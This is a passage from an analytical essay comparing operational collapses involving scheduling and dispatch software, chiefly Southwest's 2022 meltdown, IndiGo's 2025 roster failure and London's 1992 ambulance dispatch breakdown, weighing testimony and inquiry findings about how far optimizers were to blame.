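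The fullest accounts come from the Senate hearing *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, held on 9 February 2023. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, and Watterson (2023), Southwest's chief operating officer, submitted written testimony, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) printed along with the senators' questions. They agree on most of the events but disagree about the cause.

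Nobody at the hearing disputed that the harm was serious. The head of a passengers' group told the senators about a woman who needed her epilepsy medicine and drove ten hours because Southwest had no flight for days. Senator Tammy Duckworth described a passenger with stage-four cancer who got stuck in Chicago on the way home for treatment.

### Baker and SkySolver

Southwest used two separate programs to repair its schedule when flights were delayed or cancelled. Dispatchers rerouted aircraft and passengers with Baker, which the airline wrote itself and which took little account of crews. Crew schedulers used SkySolver, a General Electric product that several airlines use, to find pilots and flight attendants for the remaining flights. SkySolver produced separate solutions for pilots and flight attendants, and Murray says that these could contradict Baker's plan.

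Suppose a late aircraft leads Baker to cancel a flight from Denver to Phoenix. Another aircraft is already in Phoenix and can fly the evening service to Las Vegas, so the plan looks good for aircraft and passengers. But the crew for the Las Vegas flight was due to arrive on the cancelled flight, so the evening flight has no pilots. A solver that handles aircraft and crews together, like the one at KLM, would take the missing crew into account when deciding whether to cancel the first flight. At Southwest, SkySolver had to find a replacement crew afterwards, by calling up a reserve crew or by sending another crew to Phoenix as passengers (known as deadheading).

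SkySolver was good enough for most disruptions. Southwest's executives told The Wall Street Journal that it had helped them through recent hurricanes and snowstorms, and that the program, an off-the-shelf product Southwest had customized, was near the end of its life (*How Southwest Airlines Melted Down*, 2022).

SkySolver only proposes changes. The assignments are stored in a third system, the crew scheduling software underneath it. Watterson told the Senate Commerce Committee that this system "functioned fine during the meltdown", but it could still hold false information if nobody updated it.

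### From 20 to 30 December

On Tuesday 20 December, Southwest's managers told the pilots' union that Chicago's Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights. They believed they had enough time to process the cancellations. By Murray's account, they had too few covers to protect engines from the cold, had no schedulers on reserve and offered overtime incentives too late.

A blizzard reached Denver on Wednesday night, with a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). Southwest cancelled almost all its flights at its two largest stations, Denver until Friday morning and Midway from midday on Thursday until the end of Friday. Watterson attributes the cancellations to too little de-icing equipment, frozen hydraulics in the jet bridges, trouble with the fuel for ground vehicles, and awkwardly placed gates and de-icing pads.

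A quarter of Southwest's flight crews start and end their work at those two airports, usually in three-day pairings. A crew stuck in Denver on Thursday also leaves flights on Friday and Saturday without a crew, in cities where the weather may be good. It can rejoin its pairing only if a scheduler finds it a later flight.

On Thursday 22 December, Southwest began to cancel many flights at short notice, some within two hours of departure. It normally cancels in batches, well ahead of time. The schedulers had to start again on the next day's plan, which they had already built to allow for delays, duty limits and rest. On Friday, Baker produced a recovery plan that did not match the crews available. A vice president sent a memo that blamed sick calls, fatigue and pilots' reluctance to fly overtime. The union says that Southwest was meanwhile using up its reserve pilots before paying volunteers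 for overtime, to save money.

Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, says the airline diverged from the rest of the industry on Saturday 24 December. In AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown*, he says the airline had a good plan that night to fix the problem, and another the following night. By the morning of the 26th, it still had not cleared the old problems and was in worse shape than he had expected.

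That weekend, the schedulers told dispatchers they could take no more inquiries. Pilots and flight attendants spent hours on hold for instructions, and Murray told the senators of one call that lasted 17 hours. Some crews had no hotel rooms, so they could not get the legally required rest before their next duty. Several key airports were in danger of gridlock, which can happen when arriving aircraft need gates still occupied by aircraft waiting for crews. Southwest cancelled more flights to prevent this, and those cancellations disrupted more crew plans.

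On Monday 26 December, the airline gave up on repairing the existing schedule and decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for three days. According to its own final review (Southwest Airlines, 2023), it flew about 1,500 flights a day from the 27th, down from a holiday peak of about 4,000. Staff used the time to move aircraft and crews into position for the normal schedule. Watterson told employees that schedulers were matching crews to flights by hand. On Friday 30 December, Southwest flew a full schedule again, with few problems.

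The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) puts the total at more than 16,900 flights and two million passengers. Its count is slightly higher than the airline's because it runs to 2 January and includes significantly delayed flights.

According to Murray, between 1,000 and 2,500 of the union's roughly 10,200 pilots travelled as passengers each day. One spent five days at work without flying an aircraft and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base. Murray also reported that more than 1,000 pilots had duty days of over 15 hours, and that Southwest flew 517 aircraft with no passengers, many of them on routes where it had cancelled the scheduled flight. Murray treats the empty flights as waste, but some were probably unavoidable, because Southwest had to move aircraft that were in the wrong cities, which was the purpose of the three-day reset.

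### How the crew records fell behind

SkySolver can assign a crew only if it has correct data on the crew's location and next assignment. Each late cancellation changes both for several people, and schedulers have to update each assignment. Watterson says the schedulers could not keep up with the volume, and that without updated assignments the software could not find crews for the flights that needed them.

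Here is an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose the schedulers can update 100 assignments an hour, and a normal day requires 60. If a storm raises that to 150 an hour for twelve hours, 600 assignments will be out of date by the end, and each new change will have to wait six hours. If the airline then cancels a flight two hours before departure, the system will list the crew as flying it until four hours after it should have left.

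SkySolver's designers built it to manage upcoming assignments. CIO Dive, reporting on a call with investors, said that it could not handle past problems while it solved future ones. Jordan described the software as having to solve problems "that were already in the past". If a flight should have left four hours ago, the later flights in that crew's pairing all depend on whether the crew took it.

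In the example, the backlog may keep growing after the weather clears. If changes fall back to 60 an hour, the schedulers have 40 updates an hour to spare and should clear the 600 outdated records in fifteen hours. But outdated records create more work. A crew that fails to turn up for a flight forces another change, and a pilot who phones for instructions takes up a scheduler's time. If one outdated record in ten causes a new change each hour, the 600 records add 60 changes an hour to the usual 60, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. With fewer than 400 outdated records, it would shrink.

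This would explain why Southwest's usual method failed. Jordan told The Wall Street Journal that the key to recovery is typically to keep flying, and that operations normally look decent by the third or fourth day. In the example, that is good advice only when fewer than 400 records are outdated. Cancelling two-thirds of the flights works even above that number. The usual changes fall from 60 to 20 an hour, and if the extra changes also fall by two-thirds, because crews have fewer flights to miss, the schedulers cut the backlog by 60 an hour. The real rates may have been quite different, but the pattern fits a weekend in which good overnight plans kept failing and a recovery that took three days once the airline cut its schedule.

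The shortage at Southwest therefore differed slightly from the one expected from the theory of slack. In the earlier example of ten crews, a program that minimized wages left too little time between flights. Nobody at the hearing produced evidence that a program had done this to Southwest's rosters. Watterson testified that the airline had more employees per aircraft than ever before, and the number of pilots travelling as passengers supports the union's claim that there were enough pilots. Southwest's schedulers ran out of capacity to process changes. That capacity is also a form of slack, but it belongs to the department that repairs the plan, and no crew-pairing formula would count it.

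Southwest's route network may have contributed. Its aircraft generally fly from city to city, while many rivals send theirs out and back from a hub. Samuel Engel, an aviation consultant, told The Wall Street Journal that Southwest's approach gets the most use out of aircraft and crews but makes disruptions harder to contain. Murray rejects the explanation and calls the network a competitive advantage. Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the Senate Commerce Committee that Southwest's network is not very different from other airlines'. None of them compared how different networks would have done in the same storm.

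### The union's case

Murray attributes the collapse to poor preparation for the storm, a failure to modernize Southwest's crew management, and leaders who had grown used to ignoring warning signs. He says the union had warned the company about its crew scheduling since 2014, and that Southwest had suffered a major operational failure every 18 months on average since 2011. On a podcast on 7 November 2022, six weeks before the storm, he said he feared the airline was one thunderstorm away from "a complete meltdown".

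He also contrasts the neglected software with what Southwest spent on its shareholders. The airline had bought back $13 billion of its shares since 2010, and on 7 December 2022 it announced a dividend of about $430 million. It had also added 18 cities in 16 months during the pandemic, and Jordan had told reporters in November that the airline's growth "got ahead of the tools that we have".

The best evidence for the union's view is an earlier failure. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida left Southwest unable to manage its crews, and it cancelled more than 2,200 flights over a holiday weekend, at a cost of $75 million. Frozen jet bridges and a shortage of de-icing trucks cannot explain the 2021 failure. If two different kinds of weather led to the same kind of crew failure, the airline's way of recovering was probably at fault both times. The union is not neutral, since it negotiates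 pilots' contracts with the company and had reason to blame management rather than pilots. But when Senator Ed Markey asked him, Watterson agreed that the union had warned Southwest about some of the issues behind the collapse.

Murray adds that other airlines used SkySolver during the same storm without trouble, and concludes that the fault lay in Southwest's outdated practices and patchwork of systems. But the other airlines could have had the same gap in their software and never fallen far enough behind to find it. Southwest says that the supplier has since written a new function to help "us and other airlines" work through a backlog of broken crew schedules. If so, the standard product lacked something that any customer might need. Southwest had also customized its copy, so the other airlines were not running quite the same program.

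Murray says that very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and a first officer at the time of cancellation, which implies that Southwest cancelled flights it could have flown. The figure may instead, or also, reflect errors in the records, because he also testified that the system no longer had accurate crew locations. A captain assigned to a flight in the records may have been in another city, or asleep on an airport floor after a fifteen-hour day.

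### The company's case

Southwest's explanation changed over the following weeks. On the night of 26 December, Watterson told employees that the airline had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. In January he told investors that the disruption had exposed a "functional gap" in the technology, and that the loss of automated crew scheduling was the last in a chain of failures. On 2 February, Jordan said in an interview that the biggest misconception was that the collapse had been a technology issue.

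A week later, Watterson wrote that the crew scheduling software "didn't stop working during this event". Under questioning he repeated this, then added that the software "fell down, so to speak". When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the same storm would end differently a week later, he replied that the technology "would not stop functioning".

These statements can be reconciled. SkySolver apparently kept running, and it may have done everything its designers intended. WSVN reported Jordan as saying that it "generally worked as designed", and Southwest decided to upgrade it rather than replace it. But a program without bugs can still be brittle, working as designed yet useless in the conditions where an airline needs it most.

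Watterson argued that with enough de-icing equipment at Denver and Midway, Southwest would have cancelled fewer flights, the schedulers would have kept up, and nobody would have discovered the gap in SkySolver. He therefore called winter operations the root cause. The airline's final review, which drew on an assessment by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, reached a similar conclusion. It named three causes: too little winter equipment and staff, waves of late cancellations that forced schedulers to rely on slow manual work, and poor communication between departments.

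The same reasoning applies to the last failure in the chain as to the first. If SkySolver had been able to work through a backlog, Southwest would still have lost two days at Denver and Midway, but it might have recovered when other airlines did. Watterson expected work on the winter equipment to take several years, but the software fix had already been through two rounds of tests. He told the senators that it would go live the next day, about six weeks after the reset. Southwest had had fourteen months between the failure in Florida and the December collapse to make such a fix.

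Murray doesn't blame the program either. He told the senators that the solution "isn't an IT fix" and that Southwest had to change its process for connecting crews to aircraft. The two sides disagree about which of the company's decisions mattered most, but both treat SkySolver only as a tool that people had relied on too heavily or improved too late. In contrast, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the case under a title that makes the solver the cause, "Southwest Airlines Crew Scheduling Solver Degenerates Flight Network".

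There is some evidence that SkySolver also produced bad solutions. Murray told The Wall Street Journal that during the storm it assigned one pilot to ride as a passenger from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, and back the next day. The union had complained for years that the program sent crews on roundabout trips. The pilot's trip could have made sense when it was assigned, if he was meant to work a later flight that the airline then cancelled. Judging how common pointless trips were would require the data the program had at the time, which none of the accounts provides.

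### What the regulator punished

In December 2023 the U.S. Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million for how it had treated passengers. The department found that Southwest had violated the law by failing to provide adequate telephone help to hundreds of thousands of people, failing to notify more than a million promptly about changes to their flights, and sending thousands of refunds late. Southwest denied breaking any law and said it agreed to the order only to settle the case.

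Software other than the optimizers contributed to these failures. Southwest built a website to speed up refunds, which worked for most passengers. But a passenger who typed the letter O instead of a zero in the booking code got no refund and no error message. The site had not asked for contact details, so the airline could not tell passengers that it had rejected their requests. Thousands of people wrongly thought they had applied for a refund, and Southwest paid them only after the department audited its records. The form was simple, with strict rules, but it left people less able to find out what had gone wrong than many far more complex programs do.

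The department had also been investigating whether Southwest had sold an unrealistic schedule. Of the official inquiries, this one came closest to the question of whether the airline had planned with too little slack. The department closed it as part of the settlement and made no finding. The rule against unrealistic scheduling might not have applied anyway. Senator Ted Cruz argued at the hearing that it covers single routes that run more than 30 minutes late more than half the time, and does not let the department judge an airline's whole schedule.

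Southwest had to pay only $35 million of the penalty in cash. It received a $33 million credit for frequent-flyer points it had already given passengers, and another $72 million credit for issuing $90 million in vouchers over three years to passengers it delays in the future.

The collapse cost the airline far more than the fine. It paid passengers over $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan* reports that the cancellations led to a loss of $220 million in the last quarter of 2022, and that Southwest expected to lose another $300 million to $350 million in the next quarter as customers booked elsewhere. So the airline had strong financial reasons to prevent a collapse. It seems both to have misjudged the risk and to have left some of the cost to others. The passengers' group at the hearing estimated that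 Southwest also avoided paying more than half a billion dollars in compensation because American law does not require it for delays on domestic flights.

### A reconstruction without crews

*Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, a 2025 statistical study by Charles Dawson and colleagues, used public flight records to study the collapse. Its model simulates a day of flights from guesses about what those records don't show, such as how long aircraft spend taxiing and de-icing at each airport and how many aircraft start the day there. A learning algorithm then searches for the guesses that best reproduce the actual delays and cancellations.

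The study covers only the first four days of the disruption, before Southwest began to reset its network, and at most the ten busiest airports. The model included between 405 and 497 flights a day at these airports, about a tenth of the airline's holiday schedule. An ordinary algorithm trained on so few disrupted days would tend to fit chance features of those days rather than the pattern of the failure. To make this less likely, Dawson and colleagues also trained theirs on normal days, and used several random samples of the disrupted ones.

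The results confirm that the trouble began with the weather. Aircraft took longer to leave Denver, Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not Las Vegas, which did not. The study also found that the number of available aircraft looked normal on the first day, but a growing shortage spread across Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three. Nearly half of the aircraft bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix pass through Denver or Midway first, so a blizzard in Colorado could leave Las Vegas short of aircraft.

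The model has no variable for crews. A flight's chance of cancellation depends only on the airport's basic cancellation rate and on whether aircraft are short. If Southwest cancelled a flight from Las Vegas because the pilots were stuck in Denver, the algorithm has to attribute the cancellation to one of those two causes. Some of the aircraft shortage it inferred may therefore have been a shortage of crews.

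The company's account is another reason to suspect this. Watterson said on 26 December that Southwest had aircraft available but could not match crews to them. His statement doesn't strictly conflict with the study, because the study ends before then and an airline can have plenty of aircraft in the wrong places. Crews also travel on the aircraft they fly, so in the first days the same blizzard would have held up both. But the study cannot separate a shortage of aircraft from a shortage of crews, and it offers no evidence about SkySolver. Dawson and colleagues suggest using the fitted model to test other schedules and recovery methods under the same conditions. The case still lacks that comparison, which they leave for later work, and the model would have to include crews before it could test a crew solver.

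### The repair

By December 2025, Southwest had paid $24 million of the $35 million it owed in cash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) cancelled the remaining $11 million and gave the airline credit for investing $112.4 million in its operations control centre. The investment paid for tools for assigning gates and planning flights, a new system for controlling aircraft movements, and "optimizers to improve aircraft and crew network recovery". The department cited Southwest's improved rankings among the ten largest American carriers, from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completing its flights in 2022 to third for both in the first nine months of 2025.

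The department attributes the improvement to the investments, but the rankings are weak evidence for that. Southwest already ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, as Watterson testified, before it had installed the first fix to SkySolver. A ranking also depends on how well the other nine airlines did, and an average over nine months mostly reflects ordinary days. Southwest was also performing well on ordinary days just before the storm, completing 99.1% of its flights in the last quarter of 2022 up to that point.

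After the collapse, Southwest bought de-icing trucks, trained extra staff to help the schedulers in a crisis, and paid for more capable optimizers. The regulator then rewarded it for doing so. Both evidently thought that Southwest had optimized its recovery too little, or had used the wrong kind of optimization, which handled aircraft and crews separately. If Southwest had believed that an optimizer had removed too much slack from its schedule, the obvious response would have been to loosen the schedule, but Jordan told investors in March 2023 that neither the business model nor the route network needed structural changes.

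They could be wrong, since a looser schedule would have cost Southwest money every day and the regulator never ruled on whether the old schedule was realistic. But their view fits the sequence of events better than the idea that an optimizer caused the collapse by pursuing its objective too well. SkySolver contributed mainly because it stopped being useful once the crew records fell behind, and Southwest depended on it and had too few schedulers to do its work by hand.

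## Other collapses of rosters, routes and dispatch compared

Nobody showed that Southwest's rosters were too tight before the storm, but a government inquiry found that rosters at IndiGo, India's largest airline, were too tight. Between 3 and 5 December 2025, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. The inquiry listed "over-optimisation of operations" first among the causes, according to The Tribune's *DGCA slaps Rs 22-cr fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* (2026). Software played a different part in each of four other well-known collapses, at Delta, Comair, a Kentucky school district and the London Ambulance Service.

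### IndiGo's rosters

IndiGo carries about two-thirds of India's domestic passengers and flew some 2,300 flights a day before the crisis. It makes money by keeping aircraft and crews busy. ThePrint's *How pursuit for profit led to IndiGo’s unravelling* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says IndiGo's planes usually spend 20 to 25 minutes on the ground between flights, against an industry average of 45. Shakti Lumba, the airline's first head of operations, told Bloomberg that one cancelled flight would affect at least six others, and that IndiGo had developed this way of working when its fleet was less than half its present size.

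The shock was a set of new legal limits on pilots' duty, which India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced in January 2024 to reduce fatigue. DW reports that the limits raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 and cut permitted night landings from six to two. The last phase took effect on 1 November 2025. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, Naidu (2025), the minister of civil aviation, told parliament that IndiGo had promised full compliance and confirmed it was ready for its winter schedule.

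IndiGo was not ready for the new duty norms. "Crew rosters were designed to operate at the limits of permissible duty periods," the regulator said in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *IndiGo Now Has Enough Pilots To Meet New Duty Norms*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem predicts this for any plan that counts only cost. Such a plan is also fragile when the legal minimum rises. If an airline gives each of 1,000 pilots exactly 36 hours of weekly rest, a new minimum of 48 hours makes all 1,000 rosters illegal. If it had spread its pilots' rest evenly between 36 and 60 hours, half the rosters would still be legal.

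IndiGo said it needed more than 2,422 captains for its Airbus fleet and had 2,357, according to Eastern Mirror (2025), a shortfall of 65, or less than 3%. The airline usually operates about 2,300 flights a day, roughly one per captain, counting days off, so 65 missing captains should mean about 60 fewer flights a day. On 5 December IndiGo flew only 706 flights, by Naidu's count, about 1,600 fewer than usual. Some of those cancellations may have been a deliberate reset like Southwest's. Most of the rest must have come from disruption spreading through rosters that had no slack to absorb it.

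C. S. Randhawa, the president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, makes a similar point in The Core's *IndiGo Crisis*. He says that a shortage of 60 or 70 captains could explain five or ten cancellations but not the more than 3,000 that occurred, and concludes that the new duty rules were not the cause. He blames the winter schedule, which added about 150 flights, and new software that IndiGo was introducing to get more use out of its aircraft and crews. Pilots' groups wanted to keep the new rules, so Randhawa had a reason to play down their effect, and five or ten looks too low. But his account fits the inquiry's fairly well, because a small shortage does much more harm to an airline without reserves.

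*DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* (Patel, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that delays and cancellations had been cascading across IndiGo's network since late November. Bloomberg's sources trace the collapse to a technical glitch that delayed late-night check-ins on the evening of 2 December, but given the earlier disruption, the glitch can have been a trigger at most.

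After the rosters failed, IndiGo also seems to have lost track of its crews. One flight left with three cabin crew assigned to another flight, which then could not leave. A pilot waited for days in a Middle Eastern hotel for instructions. Randhawa said that aircraft, pilots and cabin crew were all available while flights stayed grounded, which is almost word for word what Southwest's managers said in 2022.

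### What "over-optimisation" establishes

The inquiry's full report is confidential, as Patel notes. The public summary does not name IndiGo's rostering program, state its objective or explain how far planners could overrule it. An airline of this size almost certainly uses a solver to build its rosters, and rosters at the legal limit look like a solver's work. But "over-optimisation" could equally describe managers who sold more flights than their pilots could fly. The summary explicitly criticises software only for "deficiencies in system software support", which suggests that the programs did too little.

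The regulator cautioned IndiGo's chief executive, Pieter Elbers, warned its chief operating officer and ordered the airline to remove the head of its operations control centre from any accountable post. One of the six violations it listed was a failure to balance commercial interests against crew fatigue. Elbers has since left the airline, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

IndiGo's rivals faced the same rules, so they are the closest thing to a control group in any of these cases. Air India hired more pilots, updated its rostering software and complied at least two weeks before the deadline, according to Asia News Network's *IndiGo crisis reveals why India's new air safety rules are vital*. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* (2026) reports that SpiceJet had enough capacity to run 100 extra flights for IndiGo's stranded passengers. So neither the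 rules nor the use of rostering software was enough to cause a collapse. The comparison is rough because the rivals are much smaller and IndiGo relied heavily on night flights, which the new rules restricted most.

The airline's explanation has shifted. On 3 December, IndiGo (2025) blamed "unforeseen operational challenges", including minor technology glitches, winter weather, congestion and the new duty rules. Within days it had acknowledged to the DGCA that it had failed to anticipate how many crew the rules would require. But in 2026 it called the disruption a "one-off event" and said the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, in a submission made public by the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the DGCA's findings as reported by Sharma (2026) in *IndiGo flight disruptions*, which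 attribute the disruption to failures of planning, oversight and control inside the airline. It is also hard to treat the duty rules as unforeseen when they were announced almost two years ahead.

IndiGo was flying more than 1,800 flights a day again by 8 December, helped by a government exemption until 10 February 2026 from the new safety limits on night duty and night landings. Pilots bore part of the burden of the recovery, because the airline could roster them for more night work than the new limits allowed.

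The fine was 222 million rupees, roughly $2.5 million. Nearly all of it was for breaking the new duty rules between 5 December and 10 February, the period the exemption covered. The parent company's market value fell by far more, $4.3 billion by 8 December according to Bloomberg. Customers had few alternatives, and Wolters Kluwer puts IndiGo's share of the domestic market in June 2026 at a record 66.3%. An airline that dominant has less reason to pay for slack than one whose passengers can leave.

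It is unclear whether IndiGo has added much slack since then. Mathrubhumi's *IndiGo assures stable operations after FDTL relaxations conclude* (2026) reports that the airline has 2,400 captains and needs 2,280, a margin of about 5%. If these figures cover the same pilots as the earlier ones, IndiGo went from 65 captains short to 120 spare, but only 43 of that 185-captain change came from having more captains, and the other 142 came from a lower requirement. Business Today's *Inside IndiGo’s FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that the airline added 18,000 flights and just 330 pilots over the whole financial year.

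### London's ambulances

The London Ambulance Service began dispatching ambulances by computer at 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992. The program took the details of each emergency call and proposed the most suitable ambulance, usually the nearest one free. No British emergency service had automated so much before. Dispatch fell into disarray the same day, although the program kept running. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) explains how this happened in more detail than any of the airline inquiries.

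For months, staff had used the program alongside paper records. An allocator for each of London's three divisions could correct an ambulance's recorded position or ignore a bad proposal. On 26 October managers removed the paper records, moved staff to unfamiliar desks, merged the divisions and told allocators to use only the program's proposals.

The program needed nearly perfect data on where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but radio black spots blocked some reports, and crews under pressure pressed their status buttons late or in the wrong order. Staff could cope while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, the program sent two ambulances to one incident, or passed over a close ambulance for one farther away. It also produced warning messages faster than staff could clear them, and each uncleared message generated more. The growing lists slowed the program down, as did the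 shortage of nearby ambulances, because proposals took longer to work out when the candidates were far away.

Patients still waiting rang again, and at the worst point callers waited about ten minutes on average for an answer. Angry crews became less careful with the buttons, which made the data worse. At one stage somebody cleared the queue of warnings to speed up the program, which probably left more patients with no ambulance on the way.

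In London, bad records created extra work, which created more bad records. The accounts of Southwest only suggest such a loop. Southwest's collapse came during a blizzard, but London's ambulances carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average day that month. The inquiry concluded that "overall the system did what it had been designed to do", and it attributed most of the bad allocations to wrong data rather than to errors in the allocation routine.

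The second failure was different: a minor programming error crashed the whole system on 4 November, after the service had returned to partly manual working. Nobody had tested the backup properly, and it did not take over, so staff went back to pen and paper.

Managers had plenty of warning. Most of the prospective suppliers questioned the timetable, and the project team told them it was not negotiable. On launch day 81 known faults were still open, and the service itself had graded 46 of them as serious enough to affect patients. Nigel Spearing, a London MP, had written to the health secretary three times since June. He told the House of Commons that in September he had warned the service's chairman against starting the system and new staff rosters together (Hansard, 1992). Managers blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of that, and thought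 it could have been only one cause among many.

### The disputed deaths

Two days after the launch, MPs were saying that people had died. Malcolm Wicks described a woman with a heart attack who waited 45 minutes for an ambulance and died after her husband drove her to hospital. Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told another MP that some of the stories about the breakdown had "not been borne out by the facts".

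The inquiry reported four months later that no coroner's court had attributed a death to a late ambulance, and it asked the newspapers that had suggested otherwise to make this clear. Yet The Independent reported that the service had to give evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts after the breakdown.

Both statements can be true. A coroner could blame the delay only by concluding that the patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner. That is hard to establish after a heart attack, so the lack of such a verdict does not show that the delays were harmless. But some of the deaths that MPs raised had nothing to do with those two days. An 18-year-old with asthma, for example, died in July, when the crew could not find the address. London's service was also already slow. Bottomley told the Commons that it reached 64% of calls within 14 minutes, compared with 97.4% in Greater Manchester.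 The breakdown very probably put seriously ill people at greater risk, but nobody has established that it killed any particular patient.

### Crew records at Delta and Comair

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Xu and Hansen (2025) report in *Identification and Characterization for Disruptions in the U.S. National Airspace System (NAS)* that almost every major American airline then had rescheduling and crew problems that took several days to fix. Delta was affected most and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that a crew-tracking tool could not process the number of changes that followed the shutdown.

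This seems very similar to Southwest's collapse, except that the trigger was a software update rather than a blizzard. Delta blamed CrowdStrike and sued. CrowdStrike and Microsoft replied that other airlines had suffered the same crash and recovered sooner, so Delta's own systems must have been at fault. All three companies had money or reputation at stake. Both claims could be true, since CrowdStrike's update may have started the disruption and Delta's crew tracking may have prolonged it.

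Comair, a regional airline that Delta owned, had failed in a simpler way twenty years earlier. Winter storms just before Christmas 2004 forced it to change many crew assignments. Its crew-management program could record only about 32,000 changes in a month, a limit that only very bad weather was likely to expose. The usual explanation is that the program stored the count as a signed 16-bit number, which can go no higher than 32,767. When the count passed the limit, the program stopped working, and on 25 December Comair grounded all of its roughly 1,100 flights. The quality of the rosters made no difference, since even a clerk's logbook with the same limit would have failed that day.

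### Louisville's school buses

The public school district in Louisville, Kentucky, had too few bus drivers. It hired AlphaRoute, a company whose software designs bus routes, and staggered school starting times so that each driver could make more runs. On 9 August 2023, the first day of term, the last children got home shortly before 10 p.m. The district then closed its schools until 18 August, when it began to reopen them, starting with the younger pupils.

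When a bus serves several schools in turn, any delay beyond its spare time carries over to the next run, as with the aircraft in Baty and Parmentier's equation. With fewer drivers, each made more runs with less spare time between them. The plan was too tight in that respect, and the district had asked for a tight plan because it lacked drivers. But the district also changed nearly everything on one day, before drivers knew their new routes or small children knew their new stops. Some drivers said afterwards that they had warned the district that the routes would not work. A more gradual introduction might have revealed the same faults with only a few late buses.

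### The cases side by side

| Case | What the software did | What changed | What failed first | Who was harmed | Time to repair | Earlier warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGo, December 2025 | Built crew rosters; objective not public | Stricter duty rules and a larger winter schedule | Rosters with almost no spare crew | Over 300,000 passengers in three days; pilots who lost new protections | Most flights back within days, with duty rules relaxed until February | Yes, from the regulator |
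| Southwest, December 2022 | Reassigned crews after disruptions | Winter storm | Winter operations, then crew records | About two million passengers | Three-day reset | Yes, from its unions |
| Delta, July 2024 | Tracked crews | Faulty security update | Windows computers, then crew tracking | Passengers on about 7,000 flights | About five days | Not established |
| Louisville, August 2023 | Designed bus routes | New routes and school hours, too few drivers | Running times | Schoolchildren and their families | Schools began to reopen after nine days | Yes, according to drivers |
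| Comair, December 2004 | Recorded crew assignments | Winter storms | Limit on monthly changes | Passengers on about 1,100 flights on 25 December alone | Several days | Not established for the limit itself |
| London Ambulance, October–November 1992 | Proposed an ambulance for each call | Staff lost paper records and the power to overrule | Data on ambulances | Patients who waited, some for hours | Partly manual after two days; paper after the crash | Yes, from suppliers and MPs |

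Some causes of these collapses also occur in systems that optimize nothing, so they aren't evidence about optimization. Comair's counter failure and London's crash on 4 November were plain software faults, which can also happen in payroll software or a telephone exchange. Poor rollouts made things worse in Louisville and in London's first two days, and a hospital that replaces its patient records system in one night runs much the same risk.

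Plans that were too tight by design are evidence about harm from optimizers. IndiGo is the only clear case, and Louisville is a partial one. Even in these cases, the search for the cheapest plan and the managers' wish for a cheap plan both favored tight plans, and the published findings don't show how much each contributed.

At Southwest, in London's first two days and probably at Delta, a program worked from records that were no longer accurate. Optimization is less clearly to blame in these cases, since a person with the same records would also make mistakes. But an optimizer is worse off in two ways. A person may notice that a record looks wrong, as London's allocators did while they still worked on paper. And a search for the best option tends to select errors that make an option look better than it is, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose that one of ten ambulances is across the city,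 but its record puts it around the corner from the patient. Even though only one record in ten is wrong, a program that always picks the nearest ambulance will choose that one every time, while an allocator who knew the crews might not. London had errors of this kind and also errors in the other direction, such as a free ambulance recorded as busy, which merely waste a good option.

### What case reports leave out

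All six cases are in the table because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often optimizers fail. Xu and Hansen's study gives some idea of how common serious disruption is in air travel. They sorted 4,869 days of American air traffic between January 2010 and July 2024, leaving out the worst of the pandemic, by the delays and cancellations in each region. Airlines used crew solvers throughout that period. Traffic ran relatively smoothly on 81.5% of the days, and the two most disrupted types of day made up about 2%, or some 95 days.

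That is still not a failure rate for optimizers, because the study classifies days by how flights ran, not why they ran late, and one airline's collapse can disappear in a national average. Calculating a failure rate would need a count of the optimizers in use and an agreed definition of failure. Catalogues such as the AI Incident Database record failures but not uneventful days.

Case reports also leave out what the software saved. IndiGo made a profit within three years of its launch, in a business notorious for bankruptcies, and its tight schedule worked for most of two decades. The regulator called the schedule "over-optimised" only after it failed. In London, the paper system that the software replaced was also slow and prone to error. The inquiry into the disaster recommended that the service keep planning for computerised dispatch, but introduce it in stages and with a tested backup.

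Similar caution applies to the warnings. In four of the six cases, somebody had warned managers of trouble, or says they had. This is less damning than it looks, because staff, unions and suppliers also warn about projects that turn out well, and nobody holds inquiries into successful projects. London's 81 open faults are better evidence than most of the warnings, because the service itself had graded them before the launch.

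The way cases are selected can also hide harm, because inquiries follow sudden, public failures where there is one organisation to question. A roster that leaves pilots slightly more tired every week, or a work pace that injures people one at a time, causes no such failure. If optimizers do much of their damage in these ways, a list of collapses will miss most of it.

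## Injury statistics and company studies of warehouse pace

Most evidence on whether a fast work pace injures people comes from injury statistics. Amazon's warehouses are the best-documented case. The company employs more than 740,000 people at over 1,000 American warehouses, must report their injuries to the government, and has itself studied the link between pace and injuries.

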